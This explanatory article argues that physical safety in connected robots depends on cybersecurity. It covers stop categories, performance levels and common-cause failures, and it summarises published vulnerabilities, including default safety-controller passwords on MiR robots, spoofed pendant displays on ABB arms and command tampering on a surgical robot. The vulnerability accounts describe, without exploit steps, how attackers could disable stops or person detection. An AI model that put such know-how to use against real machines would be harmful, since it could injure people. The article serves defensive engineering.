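# Safety mechanisms as security requirements in internet-connected robots: why physical safety depends on cybersecurity

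## How robots are kept safe and how they are connected

Robot safety is the branch of engineering that keeps machines that move by themselves from injuring people nearby. It relies on safety functions, which are functions whose failure could directly raise the risk of injury. Examples include a button that stops the motors and a scanner that halts a vehicle when someone steps in front of it. Switches and relays used to perform these functions, but many current robots use software, stored settings and data messages instead. Many of these machines are connected robots, which exchange data with other machines by cable, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a mobile network or a cloud service. Someone who can alter the software or the messages may be able to weaken the protection. Cybersecurity, the defence of computer systems against deliberate interference, has therefore become part of robot safety.

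Hacking played no part in two early deaths caused by robots. In 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed a storage rack to count parts by hand, and an arm that fetched parts from the same rack struck his head. *Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018) reports that the plant had no fence, no alarm and no sensor that could have changed the arm's behaviour. Two years later an arm at a Kawasaki plant in Japan pinned Kenji Urada against a machine. That robot had a fence that would have cut the power if unhooked, but factory officials said Urada had apparently jumped over it.

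### The parts of an arm and of a mobile robot

Two common examples are the jointed robot arms that the Danish company Universal Robots makes for work next to people, and the MiR250, a low self-driving platform from MiR that carries goods around factories and warehouses.

The arm and the platform both move using drives, which are motors and the electronics that power them. The arm has a drive at each joint, and the platform has one at each driving wheel. Encoders measure how far a joint or wheel has turned, and the platform also has laser scanners that measure the distance to nearby objects. A movement controller, which is an ordinary computer in most respects, runs the task program, reads these sensors and sends commands to the drives. A worker teaches the arm a task using a control pendant, a hand-held unit with keys and usually a screen. An internal network carries data between all these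 parts.

The US workplace regulator OSHA, in its manual for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, counts the tool at the end of the arm, such as a gripper or a welding torch, among a robot's main components. However, Universal Robots warns in its *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* that the arm's safety system does not monitor the tool or its cable.

The safety controller is the computer or circuit that carries out the safety functions. The movement controller could in principle do this too, but *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), explains that controllers built for production normally don't meet the safety requirements, so an independent system has to supervise them. In the layout DGUV describes, two processors compare their data and control a shut-down device such as a power contactor, a heavy switch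 between the supply and the motors. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of this in the MiR100, an earlier platform from the maker of the MiR250. Its laser scanners feed a safety PLC (a small programmable industrial computer), which cuts motor power when an object comes too close.

### Stopping, slowing down and keeping away

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to end or avert danger. The button is red on a yellow background, and DGUV calls for one at least at every place of operation. Releasing the button must not restart the machine; restarting takes a separate action. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* says that pressing the button stops all the arm's joints and then removes power. The company advises against relying on it for everyday protection because it works only when somebody presses it.

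The robot's safety system triggers a protective stop without human action, for example when a gate in a fence opens or someone walks through the beams of a light curtain. On the platform, the safety system selects one of several stored protective fields, which are zones around the vehicle, to suit its current speed. According to MiR's *Safety functions overview*, the platform stops when an unexpected object is inside the field and drives on by itself once the field has been clear for two seconds. The platform will stop within the field only if the load, its centre of mass and the friction of the floor are within specification.

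Automatic restarts have hurt people. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker. Nothing in the account suggests that a part was broken, but the signal did not indicate whether someone was in the robot's way.

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop removes it immediately, and the joints brake as fast as they can, even if the arm leaves its planned path. In a category 1 stop, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines it, the motors bring the robot to rest along the path and then lose power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on afterwards, so something has to check continuously that the robot is standing still. The MiR250's emergency stop is category 0, and the arm's is category 1.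 According to DGUV, category 0 stops wear out the brakes, while category 1 stops depend on drive electronics that manufacturers do not normally build for safety. If those electronics fail during a stop, the robot may coast or even accelerate, so a safe timer has to cut the power even if the robot is still moving.

Speed limits matter most when a worker has to be inside the fence. During programming, the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, which OSHA regards as slow enough for a person to get out of the way. If safety depends on that speed, a slow program is not sufficient, and a safety function should monitor the speed. Similarly, when the platform's protective fields are off, its power cuts out as soon as either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 metres per second.

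Robot arms that share a workspace with people often limit force as well. Torque sensors in the joints detect contact, and the safety controller slows or stops the arm before the pressure can injure anyone. The permitted force depends on the part of the body, and designers have to prevent any contact with the face, temples and throat. DGUV points out that a force limit also needs a speed limit, because the robot takes time to react. Alternatively, the robot can keep its distance, slowing as a person approaches and stopping before contact. Many installations combine the two methods, so the arm can run fast until someone enters the room and then limits its speed and force.

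The enabling switch protects the person programming the robot. It usually sits on the pendant and has three positions, and the arm can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle one. Letting go stops the arm, and so does squeezing hard, which people tend to do when frightened. Holding the switch should never start a movement by itself, because a second control does that. However, DGUV acknowledges that the second control need not be fail-safe. If that control is faulty, the arm may start as soon as the worker grips the enabling switch, and DGUV recommends telling trainees about this risk.

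### Stops by wire and stops by message

In a directly wired stop, a low-voltage current runs constantly through the button's contacts and holds the power contactors closed. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, so the contactors open and the motors lose power without any program having to run. Damage to the circuit has the same effect, so a cut wire in the arm's emergency stop circuit triggers a category 0 stop. An external device can also stop the MiR250 by dropping the voltage at an input from 24 volts to zero.

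Unplugging a pendant also breaks the circuit and would halt the entire installation, so plants that move a pendant from robot to robot need a temporary bypass. DGUV warns that the bypass button may stick, or that workers may lock it in the pressed position for convenience.

A stop sent as a software message can fail in more ways, because a device has to send the data, a network has to carry it, and a program at the other end has to receive it, accept it and act on it. If the message never arrives, an ordinary program carries on as before. Safety protocols, which are message formats with built-in checks, make the receiver treat a missing or damaged message as a reason to stop.

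Two manuals from the robot maker ABB show both kinds of stop in use. The older one, *Overview of robot stopping functions*, lists two-channel hardware stops in the "run chain", the series of contacts that must all be closed before the motors get power. It lists stops made with system input signals separately. In the newer manual, *Robot stopping functions*, emergency and protective stops can arrive through dedicated safety inputs or as messages sent over safety protocols.

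Many stops combine hardware and software. The MiR100's stop begins at a scanner and ends with a physical cut in motor power, but a program in the safety PLC connects the two. ABB's older arms have hardware stops, but stored system parameters determine whether the arm brakes under control or loses power at once. A stop with a red button and a cable may therefore still depend on software.

### What happens when a part fails

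Functional safety is the engineering discipline that makes automatic protection work reliably despite faults. One of its basic ideas is the safe state, the condition a robot goes to when something is wrong, usually standing still with power removed. The platform's brakes suit this well because springs apply them when power is lost. Removing energy does not make every machine safe, though. OSHA mentions hydraulic arms that can drop on a worker when a line loses pressure.

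Another basic idea is duplication, in which two independent channels carry out the same safety function and monitor each other. Universal Robots explains that its own design does this so that one fault cannot disable the function.

Safety functions that guard against greater danger need more of this effort. The performance level, graded from a to e, limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, with e the strictest. Designers choose the level by estimating how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. If a robot could maim or kill, and people are often near it but have some chance of avoiding it, the level is d. This is also the usual level for industrial robots in DGUV's guide, normally with two channels.

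The grade belongs to a single function and not to the whole robot. MiR publishes the following for its platform:

| Safety function | Trigger | Reaction | Performance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency stop | Someone presses an emergency stop button | Power off, brakes on | d |
| Personnel detection | Scanners detect an unexpected object in the protective field | Stop within the field | d |
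| Speed monitor | A drive wheel exceeds 0.3 m/s while the fields are off | Power off, brakes on | d |
| Overspeed | The platform exceeds its speed limits | Power off, brakes on | c |
| Manual stop | Someone presses the stop button on the control panel | Power off, brakes on | b |

The first and last rows describe two buttons on one vehicle with the same physical effect, but by MiR's figures the manual stop is about 77 times more likely than the other to fail dangerously in any given hour. The 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-2 gives the emergency stop a lower default grade (c) than the protective stop (d), according to a table by the consultancy IBF Solutions.

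### The vocabulary of security

Performance levels rate protection against faults, while security covers protection against deliberate interference. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues explain that safety concerns the damage a robot may do to its surroundings, and security concerns what the surroundings may do to the robot.

Integrity means that data, settings and commands have not been changed without permission. The platform's protective fields and the arm's speed limits need integrity because the robot will enforce the limits it is given even if they are wrong. OSHA suggests checking quickly for changes since the last inspection by comparing the current checksum of the safety settings (a short value calculated from them) with the earlier one.

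Availability means that a function works when someone needs it. The availability needs of production and safety can conflict. Factory owners want robots to run without interruption, which Zhu and colleagues give as a reason why industrial robots seldom receive regular updates. A person standing in front of the robot needs the stop function to work, even though using it interrupts production.

Authentication is proof that a command or message comes from who it claims to come from. A wired button on the robot offers no such proof and hardly needs it, since whoever presses it is standing there. A command to drive, or a new set of safety settings, may come from a phone or laptop out of sight, and then the robot has to have some way of checking the sender. (Security specialists usually add confidentiality, the protection of secrets, which matters less for stopping a robot in time.)

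A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system should forbid, such as a password that is identical on every unit a company ships. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. It lets the manufacturer, the researcher who found the flaw and the factory that owns the robot be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The number does not indicate how serious the flaw is, and a robot may have no CVE numbers only because nobody has examined it.

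### Why robots went online

Classical industrial robots needed no link to the outside world, so their designers had little reason to consider intruders. Zhu and colleagues attribute the shift to connected robots to flexible manufacturing, in which a plant makes small batches or even single items, and to the use of mobile robots to move goods within a site. A robot arm that often changes tasks needs new instructions, so it exchanges data over the factory network with a manufacturing execution system, the software that schedules and tracks production. A mobile robot receives its transport jobs over Wi-Fi from fleet management software.

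Companies adopted remote service because sending a technician is slow and expensive. DGUV's guide already had a section on remote diagnosis in 2015. Phone apps made robots easier to set up. SICK, a supplier of laser scanners, advertised that a user could steer the MiR100 robot through new terrain with a smartphone and then map the terrain with a tap on the screen. Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, is also used for setup and for hand-held controllers. Service robots outside factories fetch commands and software updates from the cloud, meaning computers that a company runs elsewhere and the robot reaches over the internet. Updates also deliver fixes for vulnerabilities, so disconnecting a robot has security drawbacks as well as benefits.

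Most of these links lead first to the robot's external network, which users operate it through. In 2018 Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues wrote that external networks typically had some encryption and authentication, but the internal networks that connect sensors, drives and controllers often had none. They gave no counts, and they work for Alias Robotics, a robot security company with an interest in the subject. Zhu and colleagues, one of whom also works there, add that robots too often have exposed network or USB ports, and that this is a particular worry with mobile robots, which travel through places where hardly anyone watches them.

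## Why an attack defeats safety measures designed for accidents

Engineers design safety functions to withstand accidents such as a worn contact, a broken wire or a failed chip, and they can calculate how seldom such faults will disable a function. The calculation leaves out anyone who disables the function on purpose. The argument that physical safety can depend on security starts from this gap and has four steps:

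1. Engineers trust a safety function because its dangerous faults are rare and independent, meaning that a fault in one part or one robot does not make a fault in another more likely.
2. An attacker who can alter the function chooses the fault, the moment when it takes effect and the number of robots that have it.
3. Nobody can therefore use figures for rare, independent faults to judge how well the function will hold up against that attacker.
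4. If an attacker can alter a safety function, protecting it from alteration is a condition of keeping people safe.

Shah (2019) argues in *Security Landscape for Robotics* that safety "becomes a crucial security requirement" in internet-connected robots. Robots have always posed safety problems, Shah argues, but a connection exposes them to attacks that can cause dangerous events. Putting safety mechanisms into software raises the level of security a robot needs, because an attacker can then target the mechanisms themselves. The paper is a short review of surgical robots, industrial robots and autonomous vehicles that lists nine challenges for the field and reports no experiments. It does not discuss failure rates, and this section's argument about rare and independent faults comes from reliability engineering.

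A year earlier, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues had gone further, calling a security-first approach a "sine qua non" of safe operation. They made no exception for robots whose safety functions an attacker cannot reach. Their employer, a security company, had a business interest in this view, and their evidence does not fully support it. They cite at least 33 workplace deaths and injuries from industrial robots in the United States over 30 years. This figure is good evidence that an uncontrolled arm can kill, but it is weak evidence about attackers because, as they acknowledge, most such incidents officially count as accidents.

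The general idea is older than either paper. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud applied it to all sorts of safety-critical systems in *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe* (2013). They point out that the hazards stay the same when security is considered. A robot arm can crush a hand whether a chip has failed or an intruder has changed a setting. But the estimated likelihood of injury changes, because engineers can no longer assume that nobody means harm. The thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) makes a similar distinction between accidental and intentional threats to the integrity that safety and security both require.

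### A fault in one robot and a fault in a thousand

Engineers estimate the failure rate of a part that wears out with use by testing many copies of it. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, a university textbook chapter, gives the example of a contactor that cuts the power to a saw when someone opens its door. After 2 million operations each, 10% of such contactors have failed dangerously. To get the mean time to a dangerous failure, the engineer divides 2 million by one tenth of the number of operations in a year. If the door opens once a day, the mean time is about 55,000 years, which is a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. This means that in a large group about one contactor in 55,000 would fail dangerously each year, not that any one contactor would be expected to last that long. If the door opens once a minute for 16 hours a day, the mean time drops to 57 years, or a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶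 failures an hour.

Engineers combine such rates for the whole chain, from the sensor to the device that cuts the power, and compare the total with the performance level. Level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour.

As an illustration, take a company with 1,000 mobile robots that each run for 4,000 hours a year, and assume that their person detection is at the better end of level d:

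1,000 robots × 4,000 hours × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour = 0.4 dangerous failures a year

That is one failure somewhere in the fleet every two and a half years, or four a year at the worse end of the level. Each failure affects a single robot at a random time, and it hurts someone only if a person steps in front of that robot before anybody notices the fault.

If all 1,000 robots accepted the same password for changes to their safety settings, an attacker who knew it and could reach the robots over a network could disable person detection on all of them at once. Random faults would take 2,500 years to produce as many failures and would practically never leave the whole fleet unprotected at the same time. The attack would not degrade the hardware, so the calculated performance level would still be d.

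An attacker can also repeat a fault. Ladkin (2017), in *The Notion of Security Risk*, gives the example of a device that protects a building's electrical system and malfunctions about once a year. The risk is considered acceptable in the safety analysis because malfunctions are that rare. An intruder then reprograms the device to malfunction, and does it again the day after somebody resets or replaces it, so the malfunction happens daily instead of yearly.

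Which faults an attacker causes matters as much as how many. Designers make many common faults lead to a safe state, so a cut wire stops an arm, and a lost message stops a robot that uses a safety protocol. An attacker who wants to hurt somebody has no reason to cause these faults. They could instead set the wrong dimensions for a protective field, which leaves every part working and every message intact, so self-tests that look for broken parts may not detect the change.

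### Two channels with one weakness

Duplication also relies on independent failures. Suppose each of two channels has a 0.001 probability of being unavailable when needed. If their failures are independent, the probability that both are unavailable at once is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001.

Real channels are seldom fully independent. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides, describes two pressure sensors that both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because solids have plugged the connection they share. Engineers usually allow for such cases with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. If q is the probability that one channel fails, then:

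probability that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate faults that coincide. If 2% of faults are shared, the probability of a double failure is 0.00002 + 0.00000096, or about 0.000021. This is about 21 times as high as it would be if no faults were shared, and shared causes account for about 95% of it.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has a checklist of about 40 questions for choosing β. According to Rausand it gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the processing part of a safety function and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as contactors. With q still at 0.001, the formula gives the following:

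| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that both channels fail |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.000001 |
| 0.5% | 0.000006 |
| 2% | 0.000021 |
| 10% | 0.000101 |
| 100% | 0.001 |

At 100% the second channel is worthless, because whatever disables one channel disables the other. A successful attack that reaches both channels puts the robot in that position. (This does not give the attack itself a probability of 0.001, which is a figure for accidental faults.)

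Rausand writes that looking for shared causes means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. Someone worried about attacks can use the same list. Two channels that run the same program have the same vulnerabilities, and if they take their limits from one file, changing that file changes the limits in both. Mutual monitoring exposes a random fault in either channel, but it does not detect a wrong limit that is the same in both. Using different hardware and software in the two channels makes accidental failures of both rarer. It may also force an attacker to do the work twice, unless a single maintenance account gives access to both. Bloomfield and colleagues expected security to cause this kind of problem for "defence in depth", the principle of having several barriers that are as independent as possible.

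Engineers can check their beta factors for accidental faults against operating experience. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), written as part of a project for the petroleum industry, bases its beta factors on such experience. Operating experience cannot establish what share of future attacks will reach both channels of a particular robot, because that share depends on how the robot's designers connected the channels and on what attackers try.

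### Why an attacker has no failure rate

*Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) explains why we cannot estimate a rate for attacks, add it to the rate for faults and compare the sum with the performance level. A failure rate holds only under given conditions. Putting a heavier load on a mechanical part changes its rate, much as opening the saw's door every minute changed the contactor's, but the part still has a rate. Under other influences, there is no rate to measure. If high voltage from a railway's power supply reaches equipment that cannot withstand it, the equipment fails at once, whatever its laboratory figures. Schäbe puts a hacker in the same class and concludes that the concept of probability fails in such cases.

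Functional safety already covers some failures that engineers leave out of their probability calculations. IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures, which come from physical degradation, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the process or the documentation. A software vulnerability is more like a systematic fault than like wear, since every copy of the program has it from the first day. Engineers try to prevent systematic faults with careful specification, reviews and testing, but Schäbe acknowledges that nobody has proved these measures sufficient.

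However, an attack differs from a systematic fault because the attacker deliberately creates the circumstances that trigger a failure. An ordinary software error also causes a failure only in certain circumstances, but those vary at random, so the failures still come at random times.

Ladkin uses a single vulnerability to show where probability stops being useful. Until somebody knows how to exploit the flaw, it causes harm only by chance. Once a working method of attack exists, harm is far more likely, and how likely depends on whether somebody has the motive, skill and access. Testing a machine cannot establish the probability of an attack by, in Ladkin's example, an intruder who has just argued with a lover and wants to do damage somewhere.

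Ladkin would rate the possibility of an attack instead, on a scale of five levels:

1. Nobody knows of the vulnerability.
2. Somebody knows of it, but nobody has a way to exploit it.
3. A way to exploit it exists.
4. A means also exists of getting the attack into the particular system.
5. The attack is in place and only has to run.

The engineer can then rank dangers by considering the level together with the severity of the possible injury, but this ranking does not provide a number to add to a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour.

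Insurers put figures on burglary, which also depends on motive and opportunity, and a count of past attacks can help an owner decide which risks to deal with first. But such a count describes the attackers and tools of past years, whereas a figure of 2 million operations describes the contactor itself. An attacker may well respond to better protection by looking for another way in, while better maintenance does not prompt a relay to fail differently. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues pay particular attention to future changes in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe. Attackers become more capable and protections weaken with time, so a robot can become less safe even if nobody has changed it.

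### What a wired stop can still do

None of this applies to a safety function that an attacker cannot alter. If a robot arm's emergency stop button opens the power contactors through its own circuit, pressing it still cuts the power when an intruder has complete control of the arm's movement controller. A switch on the fence gate, wired the same way, still stops the arm when somebody walks in. A blog post from Imperial College London reports this argument as a reason why not everyone accepts that a safe system must be secure. On this view, designers can use insecure components safely if they constrain what those components can do.

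Fail-safe design also handles attacks whose effects look like faults. Lundteigen lists a European requirement that a machine under wireless control must stop by itself when the correct signal does not arrive, so jamming the radio link stops the machine. Shah regards forced stops as a security problem too. A rival manufacturer could misuse a software emergency stop to halt a competitor's entire production, and jamming a driverless vehicle's optical sensors could force an emergency stop. For a fixed arm or a low transport platform, though, a forced stop mostly affects availability, since standing still is normally safe.

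The objection holds for a fenced arm with hard-wired stops, so calling security a "sine qua non" of safety is too strong as a general claim. Shah's version is more defensible because it ties the higher security requirement to safety mechanisms in software and allows that an emergency stop can be hard-wired.

Safety therefore depends least on security where a wired circuit performs the entire safety function, and more where a separate safety controller runs its own program. Lundteigen also describes controllers that handle ordinary control and safety in one device, with separate processors or certified safety cores to keep the two apart. ISO 13849, the standard that defines performance levels, requires designers of such devices to demonstrate that ordinary functions cannot block or delay the safety functions, even during a fault. A demonstration that covers faults does not necessarily cover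 an attacker looking for a way to reach the safety functions through the ordinary ones.

### Functions that need software, and robots that need power

A contactor can only leave the power on or cut it. Limiting an arm's speed or force, or selecting a platform's protective field, requires stored values and a program to apply them. If an attacker changes those values, the wired emergency stop is still available, but a person has to see the danger and reach the button in time.

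Giving the safety functions a separate controller does not guarantee their independence either. The MiR100 had a separate safety PLC, but Zhu and colleagues report that only default passwords protected its program. A demonstration showed that an intruder could disable the emergency stop and prevent the robot from stopping for obstacles it still detected. The manufacturer acknowledged the flaw and has fixed it. This one case does not show how common the problem is, but it supports the point in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI methods for robots, that detection cannot prevent harm unless timely intervention is possible.

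Cutting the power is a good last resort only if the robot is safe without it. ISO's committee draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged and four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. Industrial safety systems typically brake the joints suddenly. According to *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project at the German university RPTU, this does not work for a humanoid because the robot would become a standing pendulum and fall over out of control, which could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. *Beyond the Collision*, an article in the trade publication Machine Design, gives the same warning about a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid.

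Some legged robots have a different kind of emergency stop. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the button on the four-legged RBQ puts all the joints into a high-damping state, in which they resist outside forces but accept no commands. The robot may need up to about a metre for a safety-related stop on flat ground, and more on slopes, according to the manual.

If a robot has to balance, the software that keeps it upright also helps keep people near it safe. Cutting the power is therefore a poor way to stop an intruder who controls that software, at least while somebody is standing beside the robot. An unnecessary stop would lose a factory some production if the robot were a fixed arm, but a balancing robot could fall and injure someone. *Not an Accident* (2026), a study of humanoid safety software, notes that researchers have paid little attention to vulnerabilities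 in balancing algorithms. The RPTU project plans to run person detection and behaviour control together on one embedded system so that the robot does not need a cloud connection. This removes one route for an attacker, but it also removes some of the separation that lets a wired stop work when the rest of the robot is compromised.

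## Tracing what each safety function depends on

A red stop button may break a circuit or send a message, and its appearance doesn't show which. Someone securing a connected robot therefore starts by listing everything each safety function depends on, including commands, stored settings, sensor data, stop signals, and the displays that show people what the robot is doing. They then mark each item that someone could change by sending data through a network, a radio link or an open port, regardless of how likely that is.

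Tracing is easiest when it starts with the physical action and works backwards. A mobile robot stops for a person by cutting power to its wheels, so the trace runs from the contactor through the safety controller to the laser scanners. The function also depends on the stored dimensions of the protective fields and on whatever measures the robot's speed, because the speed determines which field is in use.

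Each safety function needs its own list of dependencies because a flaw can disable one function and leave another intact. On 27 May 2021, MiR published advisories about two weaknesses in its robots. *PSA-004* (2021) covers two software interfaces that accepted connections without authentication. An intruder could use them to take control of the robot, but MiR says they did not affect the emergency stop, which the separate safety controller provides. *PSA-007* (2021) covers the safety controller's default passwords, which do put the emergency stop at risk. Both weaknesses score 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale for vulnerabilities, so an owner could not tell from the score which one puts the emergency stop at risk.

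### Person detection on a warehouse robot

In the MiR100 demonstration, Taurer, Breiling and colleagues (*Case study*, 2019) kept the robot from stopping for obstacles by altering the program in its safety controller, which still had its default password. Alias Robotics' *RVD#2558* (2020), the public record of the flaw, adds that navigation would keep working normally, which makes the change hard to notice before an incident. An intruder could also reconfigure the laser scanners.

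For a warehouse robot of this design, person detection has the following dependencies:

| Kind | What person detection relies on | What could happen if it is false | Can an outsider change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | Driving commands; the command that turns the protective fields off | The robot drives at a person, or stops looking for people | Driving commands: yes, on older software. Turning the fields off: not shown |
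| Stored settings | The safety program, the dimensions of the fields, the scanner configuration | The robot detects a person and drives on | Yes, if the safety controller still has its default password |
| Sensor data | Distances from the scanners; the speed that selects a field | The robot misses the person or uses too small a field | Not shown; depends on how the sensors are connected |
| Stop signals | The path from the scanners through the safety controller to the motor power | The power stays on | The contactor: no. The program that operates it: yes, as for stored settings |
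| Operator displays | The robot's own display and its web pages | Someone takes a paused robot for one that is switched off | Not shown on this robot; shown on an ABB arm |

A safety function may still protect people when its entry in the last column is "yes". An intruder who can send driving commands can steer the robot towards somebody, but the safety controller will still stop the robot if the scanners, the settings and the path to the motors are intact. False settings are worse because the safety controller has nothing to check them against.

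Some dependencies are easy to miss. Person detection depends on the speed sensor because, as MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* explains, the detection fields grow as the robot drives faster. If the measured speed were lower than the actual speed, the robot might choose a field too short to stop in. MiR treats field switching as a safety function in its own right, so one safety function can depend on another. The robot can stop for a person without its display, but the display still matters because the robot restarts by itself after a protective stop, and anyone about to reach underneath has to know whether it is paused or off.

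MiR's remedy for the default passwords also has limits. Since June 2020, MiR has shipped each robot with a unique password for the safety controller, printed on a sheet. Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw as fixed, but according to MiR's advisory, owners of older robots have to change the password themselves, so older robots with unchanged passwords are still vulnerable. Anyone who obtains a robot's unique password can still change its safety program, so the program should stay marked on the list.

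### Settings that define what is safe

The fullest published study of an industrial arm is *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues. They examined an ABB IRB 140, a six-jointed arm that lifts up to 6 kilograms and has to work inside a fence. They found vulnerabilities that let them take complete control of the arm's controller over a network, then looked at how an intruder with that control could affect the arm's accuracy, its mechanical parts and people nearby.

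To test accuracy, the researchers halved one of the settings that control how the first joint corrects its position, then moved the arm in a straight line. The tool strayed from its normal path by less than 2 millimetres. An error that small could ruin a workpiece, though it would not endanger anyone standing beside the fence. If it misplaced a weld in a car body, it could injure whoever later drives the car.

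Safety rules and the price of the equipment (about $75,000 for the whole installation) ruled out tests that might break the arm. Instead, the researchers prepared false calibration settings, and a technician who normally operated the robot concluded from the files that the arm would damage itself. The technician's opinion is weaker evidence than the measured 2 millimetres.

The study also shows that a safety limit can depend on settings that do not look like safety limits. The controller needs the weight and shape of the tool and the workpiece. Quarta and colleagues argue that if those figures are wrong, an arm that shares its workspace with people may press on someone with more than the permitted force. The list for a force limit should therefore include the stored weight of the gripper as well as the limit itself.

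Researchers at the security company IOActive (2017) remotely changed the safety limits on Universal Robots' UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms. They also disabled emergency buttons and the safety planes, virtual walls that the arm may not cross. If software can disable an emergency button, tracing what the button depends on has to continue past its wire to the motor power. SecurityWeek reported that some of the manufacturers IOActive had contacted took steps to fix their robots, while others played down the risk and released no patches.

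The ABB controller encrypted several safety-critical files, but Quarta and colleagues found everything they needed to reconstruct the keys in the controller's own software. The passwords for its user accounts were also easy to recover. ABB told the researchers that the accounts were there more for safety than for security, because they give users different roles and prevent mistakes. Such passwords may well be enough to keep an honest worker from opening the wrong menu, but they would hardly delay an intruder.

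Quarta and colleagues recommend digital signatures for programs and settings, but they did not test them on the arm. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature, which the controller uses to check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. Signatures would not catch a wrong field size that an authorised engineer signed by mistake or that an attacker signed with a stolen key.

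### What the operator sees

In another test on the ABB arm, Quarta and colleagues altered the control pendant's software so that the screen showed the motors off and the arm in manual mode. In fact, the motors were on and the arm was in automatic mode. An intruder could then have started a program while the operator believed it was safe to come close.

The false screen misled the operator about which protections applied, but it did not switch off any safety function. On this arm, the emergency stop and the enabling switch connect electrically to a safety board, which consists mostly of relays and fixed circuits that users cannot reprogram. In manual mode the arm moves only while someone holds the enabling switch, but in automatic mode it runs without anyone holding it. A worker who believes a screen that falsely shows manual mode will therefore assume that letting go of the switch is enough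 to stay safe, even though the arm can still move.

A worker whose screen shows false information can still check the IRB 140's mode by looking at the key on the controller cabinet that sets it. In the test, the key would have been in the automatic position. The emergency stop and a wired switch on the fence gate would also still work, though Quarta and colleagues warn that a misled operator may react too slowly to a sudden movement.

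Robots without fences or mode keys have fewer physical safeguards. ABB's two-armed YuMi works next to people, and its operators changed modes on the pendant's screen. Quarta and colleagues found evidence in its software that an intruder could switch modes without any action by the operator. They had no YuMi to test, so they could not confirm this on a robot.

The researchers suggest no longer trusting the pendant for important changes. The operator would have to confirm any change of mode with a switch wired directly to the controller, whatever the pendant's screen showed. The researchers did not build or test this. ABB patched or mitigated all the vulnerabilities they reported, but some are hard to remove completely without breaking the controller's startup process.

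### Commands that change after the safety check

A safety check only helps if the command that reaches the motors is the same one that passed the check. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, tested this on the Raven II, a research robot with two arms that hold surgical instruments. A surgeon steers the arms from a console that may be far away. A thousand times a second, the robot's software calculates how hard each motor should turn, compares the result with fixed limits and sends it to the motor electronics.

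Alemzadeh and colleagues assumed that an intruder was already inside the control computer, and altered the commands after the check. Security specialists call this kind of gap between checking a command and carrying it out a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. The arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and in a few cases the jump broke cables on the robot. The robot's protections halted it only after the arm had moved. A jump of that size would hardly matter on a warehouse vehicle, but it could cause an instrument inside a patient to tear tissue.

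The team's countermeasure was a detector that predicts the effect of a command before the motors carry it out, using a mathematical model of the robot's motors and joints to estimate the next position and speed. The team set the alarm limits from 600 fault-free runs of the model. They aimed to catch any jump of more than 1 millimetre within one or two milliseconds, a threshold based on advice from surgeons. To reduce false alarms, the detector reacts only if the predicted motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed are all abnormal. One prediction takes about 0.011 milliseconds on average, well within the robot's 1-millisecond cycle.

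The detector's results against the robot's own checks were:

| What the attack changed | Method | Accuracy | Dangerous cases detected | False alarms in harmless cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The surgeon's commands | Motion model | 88.0% | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| The surgeon's commands | Robot's own checks | 84.6% | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| The motor commands | Motion model | 92.0% | 99.8% | 11.8% |
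| The motor commands | Robot's own checks | 90.7% | 81.0% | 4.6% |

In their summary, Alemzadeh and colleagues give the motion model an average accuracy of 90%, only about two percentage points higher than the robot's own checks. Accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts a missed jump and a false alarm as equally bad. The two methods differ more clearly in the 1,361 runs with altered motor commands. Based on the reported percentages, about 445 of these runs were dangerous. The robot's own checks missed about 85 of them, and the motion model missed about one. In the other 916 or so runs, the model raised about 108 false alarms and the robot's checks raised about 42.

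In a hospital almost every command would be genuine, so nearly all the alarms would be false. Each alarm would hold the arm in its last safe position or trigger an emergency stop, and surgeons would probably not accept many such interruptions during an operation. The figures also come from simulated attacks, and the model covers only three of the seven joints on each arm, though these three contribute most to the instrument's position.

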